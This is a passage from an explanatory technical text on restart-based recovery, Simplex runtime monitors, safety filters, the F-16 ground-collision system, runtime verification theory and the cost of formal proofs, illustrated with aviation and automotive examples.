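The same two researchers had already tested Gray's conjecture in 2000. They studied 139 serious bugs that users had reported in released versions of three widely used programs: the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop software and the MySQL database. For each bug, they judged from the report and the code whether a general-purpose recovery system could have kept the program running by restoring its state and trying again.

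| Program | Repeatable | Depends on a condition likely to persist | Transient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 36 | 7 | 7 |
| GNOME | 39 | 3 | 3 |
| MySQL | 38 | 4 | 2 |
| All three | 113 (81%) | 14 (10%) | 12 (9%) |

Apache crashed whenever somebody requested a very long web address, and MySQL crashed when asked to count the rows of an empty table. On two operating systems, the command for a planned restart killed Apache instead. Some problems, such as a full disk, will still be there when the program tries again.

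Nine percent is far below Gray's 131 out of 132. The software may explain part of the gap, since Tandem probably tested its programs more thoroughly and the three newer programs were gaining features quickly. The studies also differ in that Gray counted every occurrence of a fault, while the later study counted each bug once, however many crashes it caused. Users may also be less likely to report a crash they cannot reproduce.

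The most important difference is probably what "trying again" means. The 2000 study assumed that the recovery system restores everything the program had in memory and repeats every request. It therefore counted a memory leak as persistent, although an ordinary reset would clear it. A restarted web server can also drop the request that crashed it and serve everyone else.

Lee and Iyer found in 1993 that Tandem's paired processes recovered from 82 percent of the software faults in its operating system. In many of those cases, the second process had started from a different state or had not repeated the task that crashed the first. In others, the fault had affected only the backup process. Without these cases, the share falls to 29 percent. So restarts often work even when the bug is repeatable, as long as the program does not return to the same state and receive the same input.

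### CrowdStrike and restart loops

On 19 July 2024, many Windows computers returned to the same state with the same input when they restarted. They were running a program from the security company CrowdStrike that looks for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel and loads early in start-up, so that it can catch malicious software that also starts early.

CrowdStrike regularly sends the program new detection rules. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one of that day's rules required it to read the 21st item in a list of only 20. The program read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. The mismatch had been there since February but had done no harm, because every earlier rule accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never tried to read it.

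Restarting did not help because the rule was stored on the disk, so the program read it again and crashed Windows again. Engineers call this a restart loop. CrowdStrike withdrew the file, and Intelligent Tech Channels reported that some computers with a good network connection could then recover by themselves. On many others, somebody had to start Windows in a reduced mode and delete the file by hand. By 29 July, about 99 percent of the computers were back online.

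Defective hardware or a corrupted settings file can cause a restart loop too. The usual protection is to count restarts in memory that survives a reset, and to set the count back to zero once the program has run normally for a while. If the count gets too high, then instead of repeating the same restart, the machine can go to a safe state and call for help, or start with an older version of its software or settings.

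CrowdStrike has since made the program check the length of the list before reading from it, and now sends new rules to a few computers first. On 19 July, going back to the previous day's rules would have stopped the crashes. The fault would still have been in the program, as it had been since February, but nothing would have triggered it.

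## How does a monitor keep an unverified program within safe limits?

A car heading for a wall has no time to restart its control program, so engineers can give it a second, simpler program that takes over at once. The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, present it as a way to change control software safely while the system is running. A new version may contain undiscovered mistakes, so something dependable must be able to take control from it.

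### The parts of Simplex

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. The fast program can access the list only through a small piece of verified code, which lets it rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. When the fast program finishes, the verified code goes through the list once to check that the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct, whatever the fast program does.

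Control software is harder to check, because nobody can tell whether a single steering command is correct. Simplex therefore uses a weaker test. It rejects a command if the machine might end up in a state that the simple program can't handle, and lets all other commands through, even bad ones.

A Simplex system has four parts:

- The primary controller is complex, capable and unverified, and it runs the machine nearly all the time.
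- The backup controller is simple and well verified. It runs alongside the primary controller, so that it always has a command ready.
- The decision logic reads the state of the machine and determines which of the two controllers should be in charge.
- The switch passes that controller's commands on to the brakes, motors or rudders.

The safety argument depends on the last three parts. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, slides on Sha's 2001 paper of the same name, Foo says the backup controller should use well-understood control methods, a bare operating system and simple, established hardware, while the primary controller can use neural networks and run on ordinary commercial systems.

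Engineers still have to show that the backup controller will work when the primary one goes wrong, and Sha lists three things to verify. Faults in the primary controller must not be able to corrupt the backup controller or the switching software. The backup controller must always run on time, even if the primary controller tries to use the whole processor. It must also work correctly under every fault the designers have assumed. Engineers can meet the first requirement by building the backup controller directly into a programmable chip, where faults in the operating system cannot reach it.

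Sha's group at the University of Illinois put such a system on the web. It balanced a real pendulum upside down, and visitors could replace its control program while it was running and even plant bugs. Foo reports that when the balancing got worse, the system took back control and kept the pendulum from falling.

### The recovery region

The recovery region is the set of states from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe. The monitor must switch to the backup controller at the boundary of this region, because switching at the safety limit itself would be too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet violated the safety limit, but no controller can stop it from hitting the wall.

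The recovery region depends on both the machine and the backup controller. Better brakes make it larger, and so does a backup controller that brakes harder.

For many machines, engineers describe the region with a Lyapunov function, named after a Russian mathematician. It assigns a number to every state, rather like an energy, and the number keeps falling for as long as the backup controller is in charge. If the machine starts with a number of 1 or less, it can therefore never get above 1. Hobbs and colleagues work this out for a weight on a spring, whose backup controller pulls it towards the middle and damps its motion. Here x₁ is the position and x₂ the velocity, in units that put the limits for both at −1 and 1. The recovery region is

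V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂² ≤ 1

On a graph of position against velocity, the limits form a square and this region is an ellipse inside it. Under the backup controller, V falls at a rate of 0.2x₁² + 2x₂², which is positive except at rest in the middle.

If position and velocity are both 0.5, V is about 0.63 and the primary controller stays in control. If both are 0.9, V is about 2.03. The weight is still within its limits, but it will overshoot the position limit in less than 0.15 seconds even if the backup controller takes over immediately, so the decision logic should have switched earlier.

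Now suppose the weight is at rest at 0.95. V is about 1.08, so the decision logic switches, although the backup controller could have kept the weight within safe limits from there. The ellipse leaves out some safe states, as regions defined by a simple formula usually do.

With more than two quantities, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid, and standard software can find the largest one that fits inside the limits. This method works best for machines whose behaviour is close to linear. For systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, Yang, Islam and colleagues find the region with a related kind of proof called a barrier certificate. Chemical processes often have no precise model, and Foo notes that engineers may then have to find the region by experiment, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the experiments.

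### A braking car

Suppose the primary controller is a self-driving program, the backup controller only brakes, and a stationary obstacle lies ahead. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 6 m/s every second. The monitor checks the distance to the obstacle every 0.1 seconds.

| | At 20 m/s (72 km/h) | At 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Travelled before the brakes respond | 4 m | 6 m |
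| Travelled while braking (speed² ÷ 12) | 33.3 m | 75 m |
| Stopping distance | 37.3 m | 81 m |
| Travelled between two checks | 2 m | 3 m |
| Distance at which the monitor must act | 39.3 m | 84 m |

The last two metres at the lower speed are necessary because the car may be 37.4 m away at one check, just outside its stopping distance, and only 35.4 m away at the next. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at one and a half times the speed the car needs more than twice the distance.

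These figures are for a car that holds its speed until the brakes respond, but an unverified program might be accelerating the car. If the car accelerates at 3 m/s² between the checks and throughout the brake delay, it reaches 20.9 m/s and needs 42.5 m in total. A designer can make the margin large enough for this worst case. Alternatively, the monitor can calculate what state the requested command would put the car in by the next check, and reject the command if that state is outside the recovery region.

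The region is also valid only for the car as the engineers modelled it. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine behaves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works for it. If worn brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s², it needs 54 m to stop from 20 m/s. A monitor that still uses a stopping distance of 37.3 m would let the car hit the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s, or 42 km/h.

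Designers must also decide when to return control to the primary controller. If it regains control as soon as the car is back inside the recovery region, it may accelerate straight out again, and the car will jerk between full power and full braking. A latched system avoids this by leaving the backup controller in control until a separate condition is met, such as the car having stopped or a person having looked at the problem.

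### Gentler and cheaper ways to intervene

Some machines need no backup controller. Some morphine pumps have a button that hospital patients can press for another dose. Sha counts the patient as an unverifiable component, because someone in severe pain may press it too often. The pump can refuse, since one missed dose is uncomfortable but rarely dangerous. The simplest monitors only block an output in this way. Their designers have to trust both the monitor and the part that cuts off the output, as well as their own judgement that stopping the output is safe, which it would not be for the car's steering.

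A safety filter is gentler than a switch. It changes the primary controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. In the commonest type, engineers define a safety margin and limit how fast it may shrink. For the car, the margin could be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, and the rule could be that it never shrinks by more than its own length per second. (This leaves out the brake delay to keep the numbers simple.)

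When the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 60 m from the obstacle, the margin is 26.7 m and shrinking by 20 m per second, so the filter doesn't change the command. If the car is still travelling at 20 m/s at 50 m, the margin is 16.7 m and the filter requires braking of at least 1 m/s². The minimum rises to 4 m/s² at 40 m and to the full 6 m/s² at 33.3 m. A driver would find this much more comfortable than a switch that does nothing and then brakes at full force, but the filter starts to interfere sooner.

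This type of filter doesn't need a separate backup controller. Its designers must instead prove that some safe command exists in every state the filter allows, and trust the software that searches for that command many times a second. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend a backup for when the search fails. They describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where anyone can submit a program over the internet to control a group of small robots. Checking every program would take the staff far too long, so they run each one through a filter that prevents collisions.

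Both the ellipse and the filter's margin require engineers to work out a safe region in advance, which becomes very difficult for complicated machines. The computer can instead recompute a backup trajectory in every cycle. Before accepting a command, it simulates carrying out the command and then starting the backup manoeuvre. The simulated path must stay within the limits and end in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill for a car or circling in clear airspace for an aeroplane, which cannot stop in mid-air.

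If the simulation fails, the system follows the path that passed in the previous cycle. Because it always has a tested path to fall back on, the program that suggests these paths need not be verified and can even be a neural network. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019), the primary controller suggests the paths, and in every cycle it must show how it would return to the backup controller's region. If it cannot, the system carries out the last sequence that passed and then leaves the backup controller in charge permanently.

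Safety then depends on the simulation rather than on the unverified program. Small errors in the model grow as the path gets longer. The computer also usually checks only a series of points along the path, so the path could in principle cross a limit between two of them without being detected. Checking points close enough together or adding a safety margin prevents this.

### The Boeing 777

The Boeing 777 is the standard example of Simplex in service. Sha describes its two flight control programs. The normal one is new and complex, and flies the aircraft efficiently in a wide range of conditions. The secondary one uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Sha writes that under the normal program, the aircraft should stay within the region that the secondary one can handle.

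*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes the 777 in much the same way, but both accounts rely on a single 1995 paper. Sha's "should" also leaves it unclear whether an onboard monitor enforces the region or the designers simply intended the normal program to respect it. The 777 is good evidence that an old, trusted controller can back up a new one, but weaker evidence that the switching rule works, since neither account mentions an occasion when it was needed.

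### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance

The evidence is much better for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. Here the pilot is the primary controller. Flying a working aircraft into the ground is the most common cause of fighter losses and deaths, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). This happens when pilots lose their bearings, concentrate on something else, or pass out in a tight turn because blood drains from their heads.

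In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed "two recover" three times. At the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS continuously recomputes its backup trajectory. It uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on a digital map, then uses the map to build a profile of the highest ground ahead. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that the system compares this profile with the path the aircraft would take if the recovery started now. The recovery starts when that path, plus a buffer, would touch the ground. The F-16 has only one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up.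 Engineers could verify it in advance, and pilots recognise it from their training.

The developers ranked doing no harm as their first requirement, not interfering as their second, and preventing collisions as their third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false alarm would probably make pilots switch the system off.

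In 1995, researchers studied what pilots would regard as interference by having them fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still succeed, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Pilots can also interrupt the recovery, choose a smaller buffer for low flying, or turn the system off.

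To avoid doing harm, Auto GCAS sometimes does not act when it might have helped. It does not act during landing or refuelling in the air, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The last exception exists because, if the navigation system gave the wrong direction for up, the recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save the Air Force 14 F-16s, 10 people and $530 million over the rest of the aircraft's life. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, has since credited it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash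 system*. The forecast seems to have been about right for aircraft and too low for pilots, although it covered only the US Air Force and Lockheed Martin's count may include other air forces.

A count of rescues does not give a success rate, because it leaves out any equipped aircraft that crashed anyway. Some of the rescued pilots might also have recovered by themselves. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot passed out in an F-16 without Auto GCAS, fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000, regained consciousness after repeated radio calls and pulled up. Still, it seems unlikely that most of the 13 would have recovered without the system, and the air forces evidently agree. The F-35 has had it since 2019, Israel has ordered it for its F-16s, and the US Navy will begin fitting it to two of its types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

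Adding a monitor to an existing machine can be easy or very hard. Newer F-16s needed only a software update to get Auto GCAS, but older ones have analogue flight computers, which have no software to update. Taiwan flies older F-16s, and one crashed into the sea in January 2026 before the system had been installed. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) quotes a former instructor cautioning against blaming that crash on the missing system. Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed.

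### The ASTM F3269 standard

ASTM International's standard F3269 covers monitors of this kind on unmanned aircraft. The first edition follows the Simplex pattern and puts most of the verification work on the monitor, the decision logic and the recovery functions (its term for backup controllers). Developers may then use a primary controller that they could not certify under the existing rules, and change it without repeating the whole process. A second edition also allows filters. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a monitor is meant to increase confidence in a system, and that developers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

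The standard's architecture allows several recovery functions, such as one to avoid the ground, one to avoid other aircraft and one to stay out of forbidden airspace. Each is simple to verify separately, but they can conflict. A drone about to hit a hillside at the edge of forbidden airspace may have to enter that airspace to avoid crashing. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, even if the drone breaks a less important rule as a result. Engineers can instead build a single recovery function that accounts for every danger and finds a better manoeuvre, but this costs far more and takes longer.

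### Simple or permissive

A monitor is permissive if it lets the primary controller do everything that is in fact safe. Permissive monitors tend to be complicated. The braking car shows why, if the obstacle is now another car ahead, also doing 20 m/s:

| Rule for the monitor | Gap required at 20 m/s | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the gap needed at top speed | 84 m | Distance sensor, brakes, a top speed of 30 m/s |
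| Keep enough room to stop from the present speed | 39.3 m | The distance and speed sensors, and the brakes |
| Allow for the room that the car ahead also needs to stop | 6 m | All of these, plus the other car's speed and how hard it can brake |

The first rule is very easy to verify, but no one could drive in a city with it. The third would let the car join normal traffic, but if the "car ahead" turned out to be a parked lorry, the car would cover a 6 m gap before its brakes responded.

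A simple monitor leaves wide margins around obstacles, so it may keep a vehicle out of an alley that is only slightly wider than the vehicle. *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes designers who solve this by letting the unverified primary controller overrule the monitor whenever it calculates, by a more sophisticated method, that the alley is safe. Safety then depends on the primary controller again, because the monitor no longer protects against that controller's mistakes. As a test, the paper recommends assuming that the primary controller is malicious and knows every detail of the design. If it could then cause an accident, it needs verifying too.

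Jackson and colleagues argue that no conventional monitor for self-driving cars can be at once simple enough to verify, sensitive enough to prevent accidents, and tolerant enough to avoid braking needlessly. Detecting an obstacle is harder than deciding to brake. Suppose the monitor uses lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and brakes if at least 10 percent of the beams hit something close. It will miss a motorcycle that blocks only 5 percent of them. If the designers lower the threshold, snowfall may stop the car. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles would solve this, but it would probably be too complex to verify. The automatic emergency brakes in many current cars are useful even though they sometimes brake too late to prevent a collision.

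Jackson and colleagues propose a solution called certified control, in which the primary controller must supply evidence with each command. To continue straight ahead, for example, it selects lidar readings that show a clear path. Each reading is evidence that nothing blocks the line between the sensor and the point where the beam was reflected. If the readings cover the path densely enough, it cannot contain an obstacle above a certain size. The primary controller can use any method to select these readings and ignore those from snowflakes. The monitor only has to check that the selected readings are dense enough and reach far enough, which takes much less code. The sensor signs its readings electronically, so the primary controller cannot forge them.

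In both this design and the one that Koopman and colleagues criticise, the unverified program's output can lead the monitor to let the car proceed, but certified control requires evidence that the monitor can check independently. Engineers still have to trust the sensors, the brakes, the monitor and the argument that such readings mean the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues formally verified the lidar version and tried it on a model race car. They also designed a camera-based version for staying in lane but had not yet verified it.

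## Which requirements can a monitor check?

Runtime verification tools generate monitors from formal rules, which saves engineers work. Stating rules formally also lets researchers prove that no monitor can check certain kinds of rule.

### From a rule to a small program

The usual language is linear temporal logic, which adds "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Take a washing machine with one sensor on the door lock and another that detects water in the drum. Its rule for each wash could be

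locked until empty

This means that the drum must be empty at some point, and that the door must stay locked up to then.

A tool turns the rule into a machine with three states, one for each verdict. The monitor starts in "not yet known" and reads both sensors at every step. If the drum is empty, it moves to "satisfied". If there is water in the drum and the door is unlocked, it moves to "violated". Otherwise it stays where it is. In this wash, the lock fails for a moment:

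| Step | Door | Drum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | locked | water | not yet known |
| 2 | locked | water | not yet known |
| 3 | unlocked | water | violated |
| 4 | locked | empty | violated |

Locking the door again at step 4 does not change the verdict. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines a monitor as reporting a violation only when every continuation of the run would break the rule, and satisfaction only when every continuation would meet it. Neither verdict can change later, and Abate and colleagues point out that a monitor never needs more than one state for each. Complicated rules need more "not yet known" states to track the run's progress, but the monitor never has to store the whole history.

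### "Never" and "eventually"

Suppose the pump is blocked, so the drum never empties and the door stays locked. The machine is breaking its rule, but the monitor will report "not yet known" forever, because the pump could still start working in the next second.

The rule combines two kinds of requirement. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the door unlocking while there is water in the drum. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the drum emptying. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) defines both exactly. If a finite run violates a safety property, every continuation of that run violates it too. Any finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies a liveness property, so no finite run can show that the property has been violated. Every requirement about single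 runs combines one safety property and one liveness property.

| Requirement | Can a finite run refute it? | Can a finite run confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The door never unlocks while there is water | yes | no |
| The drum is eventually empty | no | yes |
| A drone reaches its destination and leaves it infinitely often | no | no |
| The drum is empty within ten minutes | yes | yes |

*Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) uses the drone example to illustrate a requirement that runtime verification cannot check.

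The last row shows the usual solution, which is to replace "eventually" with a deadline. Nobody can refute the claim that a program will eventually kick its watchdog, so the watchdog checks whether the kick comes within, say, 40 milliseconds. The original requirement doesn't specify that number, so an engineer has to choose it.

### What a monitor can prevent

Detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider studied monitors that inspect each action just before the program carries it out and can respond only by halting the program. He showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that, once broken, stay broken whatever the program does next. If a run has not yet satisfied some other kind of rule but still could, a monitor that halts it may cut off a legal run, and a monitor that lets it continue may wait forever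 for the rule to be satisfied.

Even some safety properties are impossible for a monitor to enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) shows this with two rules for a computer system. The first forbids logging in for three time units after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by refusing logins until that time has passed. The second requires the system to deliver an answer within three time units of every request. The passage of time breaks this rule, and a monitor cannot stop time. It can detect the missed deadline but not prevent it, just as a watchdog can detect a missed kick but not prevent it.

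A monitor can enforce more requirements if it can do more than halt the program. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), on the European Union's data protection law, therefore classifies every event by whether the monitor can observe, cause or suppress it. For example, if a company must delete a customer's data within 30 days, a monitor that can start the deletion can do so on day 29 if the company hasn't.

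Ligatti and colleagues analysed monitors that edit a program's output by suppressing some actions and inserting others. Suppose a payment program must eventually record every payment in an audit log. The monitor can appear to accept a payment but hold it back until the program writes the log entry, then release both together. If the program never writes the entry, the monitor never releases the payment, so every payment visible outside the system still has a log entry. The monitor can therefore enforce a requirement that something eventually happens without predicting whether it will. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

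Pretending to carry out an action fails when the program needs a real response to it. A monitor cannot get a reply to an email without sending it, and it cannot take the email back afterwards. The monitor also needs points at which everything the program has done so far obeys the rule. For example, a rule might require a program to eventually close every file it opens. If the program always opens the next file before closing the previous one, some file is always open, so the monitor would hold everything back forever. Commands to physical machines often cannot wait at all. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes a monitor for such machines that can delay or insert events at any instant, whereas earlier designs acted only at fixed intervals.

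### Requirements that compare several runs

Suppose a website replies to a failed login with "wrong password" if the account exists and "unknown user" if it does not. Either reply is reasonable by itself, but a stranger can compare them to find out who has an account. The rule that all failed logins must look the same concerns pairs of runs, and computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty. Many secrecy requirements are hyperproperties, and according to *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018), standard temporal logic cannot express them. A monitor for a hyperproperty has to remember earlier runs, and their number may grow without limit.

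A monitor can refute the rule about logins by seeing two different replies, but it cannot confirm the rule, however many identical replies it sees. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) prove in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* that a monitor can neither refute nor confirm many other hyperproperties. One example is the requirement that every run that starts from secret data must look, from outside, like some other run that starts from public data. A monitor cannot refute this requirement because a matching run may still appear later, and it cannot confirm it because the next run may have no match.

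The solution is to give the monitor information about the system. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, give it a function that generates all the runs that could start from public data. If none of them looks like the run it has just observed, the monitor reports a violation. The function is allowed to generate extra runs, though the monitor may then miss violations. If it leaves any out, the monitor may raise false alarms, so someone has to show that it leaves none out. That requires proving a claim about everything the program could do, which is the kind of proof engineers use monitors to avoid.

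### Measuring the wrong thing

A monitor can also fail on a requirement that is easy to check in theory, because it can use only what its sensors measure. One monitor on the Airbus A300 had to detect faults in a data bus, the line that carries readings between the aircraft's computers. It could not observe these faults directly, so its designers had it look for implausible readings, such as a roll rate above 40 degrees per second. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an A300, really did roll that fast while its pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The monitor raised the alarm, the bus reset itself, and the pilots' main displays went blank for a while.

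Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that this monitor did exactly what its specification required. A high probability that a monitor is flawless is worth little, they argue, when its rule is a poor sign of the event it is meant to detect. (For some tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian, nobody can write down an exact rule at all.)

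Their main example is a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005. Eleven hours into the flight, two of its four engines lost power in quick succession. The tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew's attempt to transfer it by hand only partly succeeded, according to SKYbrary's *A346, en-route, near Amsterdam Netherlands, 2005*, and they landed at Amsterdam on three engines. None of the 311 people on board was hurt, according to the first bulletin from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2005).

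Two computers controlled the pumps that move fuel between the tanks, and the "healthier" one was in charge. The crew had reset both before departure, FlightGlobal reported, and one showed a fault again shortly after take-off. Three hours into the flight, the automatic transfer from the centre tank stopped with 5,300 kg of fuel left in the tank. The computer in charge was calculating the right commands for the pumps but could no longer send them. According to the AAIB (2007), it may have kept control because the other computer's health rating was even lower.

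The aircraft also had an independent monitor that measured the fuel level and produced a warning when fuel was low. But the computer that displays warnings to the crew ignored the monitor's warning unless both fuel computers had failed, and one of them still counted as working. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had more sensors and could judge the fuel level more accurately. Investigators later recommended that low-fuel warnings be independent of the systems that control and measure the fuel, according to the CAA's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report*.

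Littlewood and Rushby conclude that checking each component against its own requirements has little benefit. Critical software usually meets those requirements already, and the mistake is often in the requirements. They would take the monitor's rules from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe. The A340's safety case would surely state how much fuel each tank should hold. A monitor that checked the distribution of fuel could have alerted the crew hours before the engines lost power. A false alarm would have done little harm, because the pilots would only have worked through a standard checklist.

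They chose this rule knowing what had gone wrong, so it is no surprise that it would have worked. But it is a good rule even without hindsight, because fuel in the wrong tank is dangerous whether the cause is a dead output, a stuck valve or a leak, and the designers don't have to anticipate each cause. A monitor that checked the fuel computer's calculations would have found nothing wrong with them.

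### Proving that the monitor matches its rule

The tool that turns a rule into a monitor may itself have bugs. NASA uses one such tool, Copilot, for experimental drones and rovers. Engineers describe the monitor in a compact language, and Copilot translates the description into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that checks each translation. It proves that for any sequence of inputs, the C program raises the same alarms as the description, at the same steps and with the same data. By default, it also proves that the C program cannot crash.

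The example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures. It signals the heating to turn on if the average is below 18 °C and off if it is above 21 °C. The verifier first proves that the description and the C program start with the same five stored values. It then proves that if the stored values match before a step, then for any new reading they also match after it, and both versions raise the same alarms. The two versions therefore match at every step. An automatic solver completed all the small proofs this required, 5 for the start and 44 for the step.

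The verifier took just under a year to build, and it found several bugs in Copilot. In one, a function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 instead of 0 when given zero. The team has since used the verifier on monitors that flew on NASA drones and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

However, the proof does not show that the rule is sensible. Suppose the room stays at 19.5 °C and the sensor produces a single wild reading of 38.2 °C. The average rises to 23.2 °C and the thermostat signals the heating to turn off, although the averaging was supposed to guard against noisy readings. The C program has this flaw because it matches the description exactly, and a verified monitor on Flight 903 would likewise have blanked the displays.

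The verifier also assumes that the compiler translates C into machine code correctly. It checks the code with compiler optimisations off, although users may turn them on for the flight software. For calculations with fractions, it normally checks only that both versions perform the same operations in the same order, so it does not detect whether rounding errors distort the result. It also assumes that the code that responds to an alarm works and does not overwrite the monitor's memory. For the NASA drones, tests and measurements provided the evidence that the monitors stayed within their time and memory limits.

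### Noticing that the world has left the model

A safety proof holds only while the machine behaves like the engineers' model of it. A proof that a car will brake in time, for example, may not hold if its brakes are more worn than the model assumes. ModelPlex checks whether the machine matches the model while it is running. Engineers first prove that the machine is safe if it behaves as the model describes. ModelPlex then generates a monitor from the model, and a proof that the machine is safe as long as the monitor raises no alarm.

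The monitor compares each measurement with the previous one and checks whether the model allows the change. Suppose that in the model, full braking slows the car by 5.5 to 6.5 m/s every second. The speed should then fall by 0.55 to 0.65 m/s in a tenth of a second. If it falls by only 0.4 m/s, the car is no longer behaving like the model, and the monitor switches to a backup controller, as in Simplex.

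Sensor error makes this harder. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to allow for errors in the sensors and in how the machine carries out commands. If each speed reading may be wrong by 0.15 m/s, a measured drop of 0.4 m/s could really be 0.6, so the monitor cannot report a violation. Over a full second, worn brakes would slow the car by 4 m/s instead of at least 5.5, a difference too large for those errors to hide, but the car would have travelled towards the obstacle for another second by then.

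How much the backup controller can do depends on what went wrong. If the primary controller has chosen a bad command, the monitor can discard it before it reaches the brakes, and Mitsch and Platzer prove that the car then stays safe. If the brakes no longer match the model, for example because they are worn, the monitor detects this only after the car has begun to behave differently. Their guarantee for this case requires the backup controller to have stepped in when the deviation began, and it assumes that the car follows the model from then on. That assumption fails if the backup controller uses the same worn brakes.

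## How much cheaper is a monitor than a proof?

The effort of proving software correct is best documented for the seL4 kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of C and a proof about 200,000 lines long. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years. The team found 144 bugs while verifying the C code, after testing and student projects had found 16.

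Ganssle's *Getting it Right* put a dollar figure on this in 2009. At $200,000 per person-year, the proof cost more than $5 million, or about $700 for each of the 7,500 lines it covered. Ordinary firmware (the software built into devices) cost $20 to $40 a line for the entire project, so proving a program cost about twenty times as much as writing it.

With a monitor, only the small trusted part needs a proof. How much this saves depends on which price of proof one uses.

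### What the price per line includes

Published prices for the seL4 proof range from about $200 to $700 a line. The sources are Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, the white paper *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), and the blog post *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016).

| Price per line | What it includes | Source |
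|---|---|---|
| about $700 | All 25 person-years, including exploratory work, tools and proof libraries | Klein |
| under $350 | Only the 12 or so person-years spent on the kernel's own proof | Klein |
| $440 | The correctness proof ($362) and later proofs of security ($78) | Potts and colleagues |
| under $400 | Design, programming and correctness proof, without the one-off tools | *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* |
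| $200 to $230 | An estimate for a similar kernel, now that the tools exist | Klein; Potts and colleagues |

The first two rows are for the same proof. The first team to prove a kernel correct needed the higher amount, and a later team could expect to need something closer to the lower one.

Ganssle's factor of twenty is also partly due to comparing a kernel with much simpler software, since good kernel code is expensive even without a proof. The 2016 blog post makes a closer comparison, between seL4 and Pistachio, an unverified kernel that a similar university group had written a few years earlier. seL4 cost only two to three times as much per line, and Pistachio's figure excludes the later cost of finding bugs.

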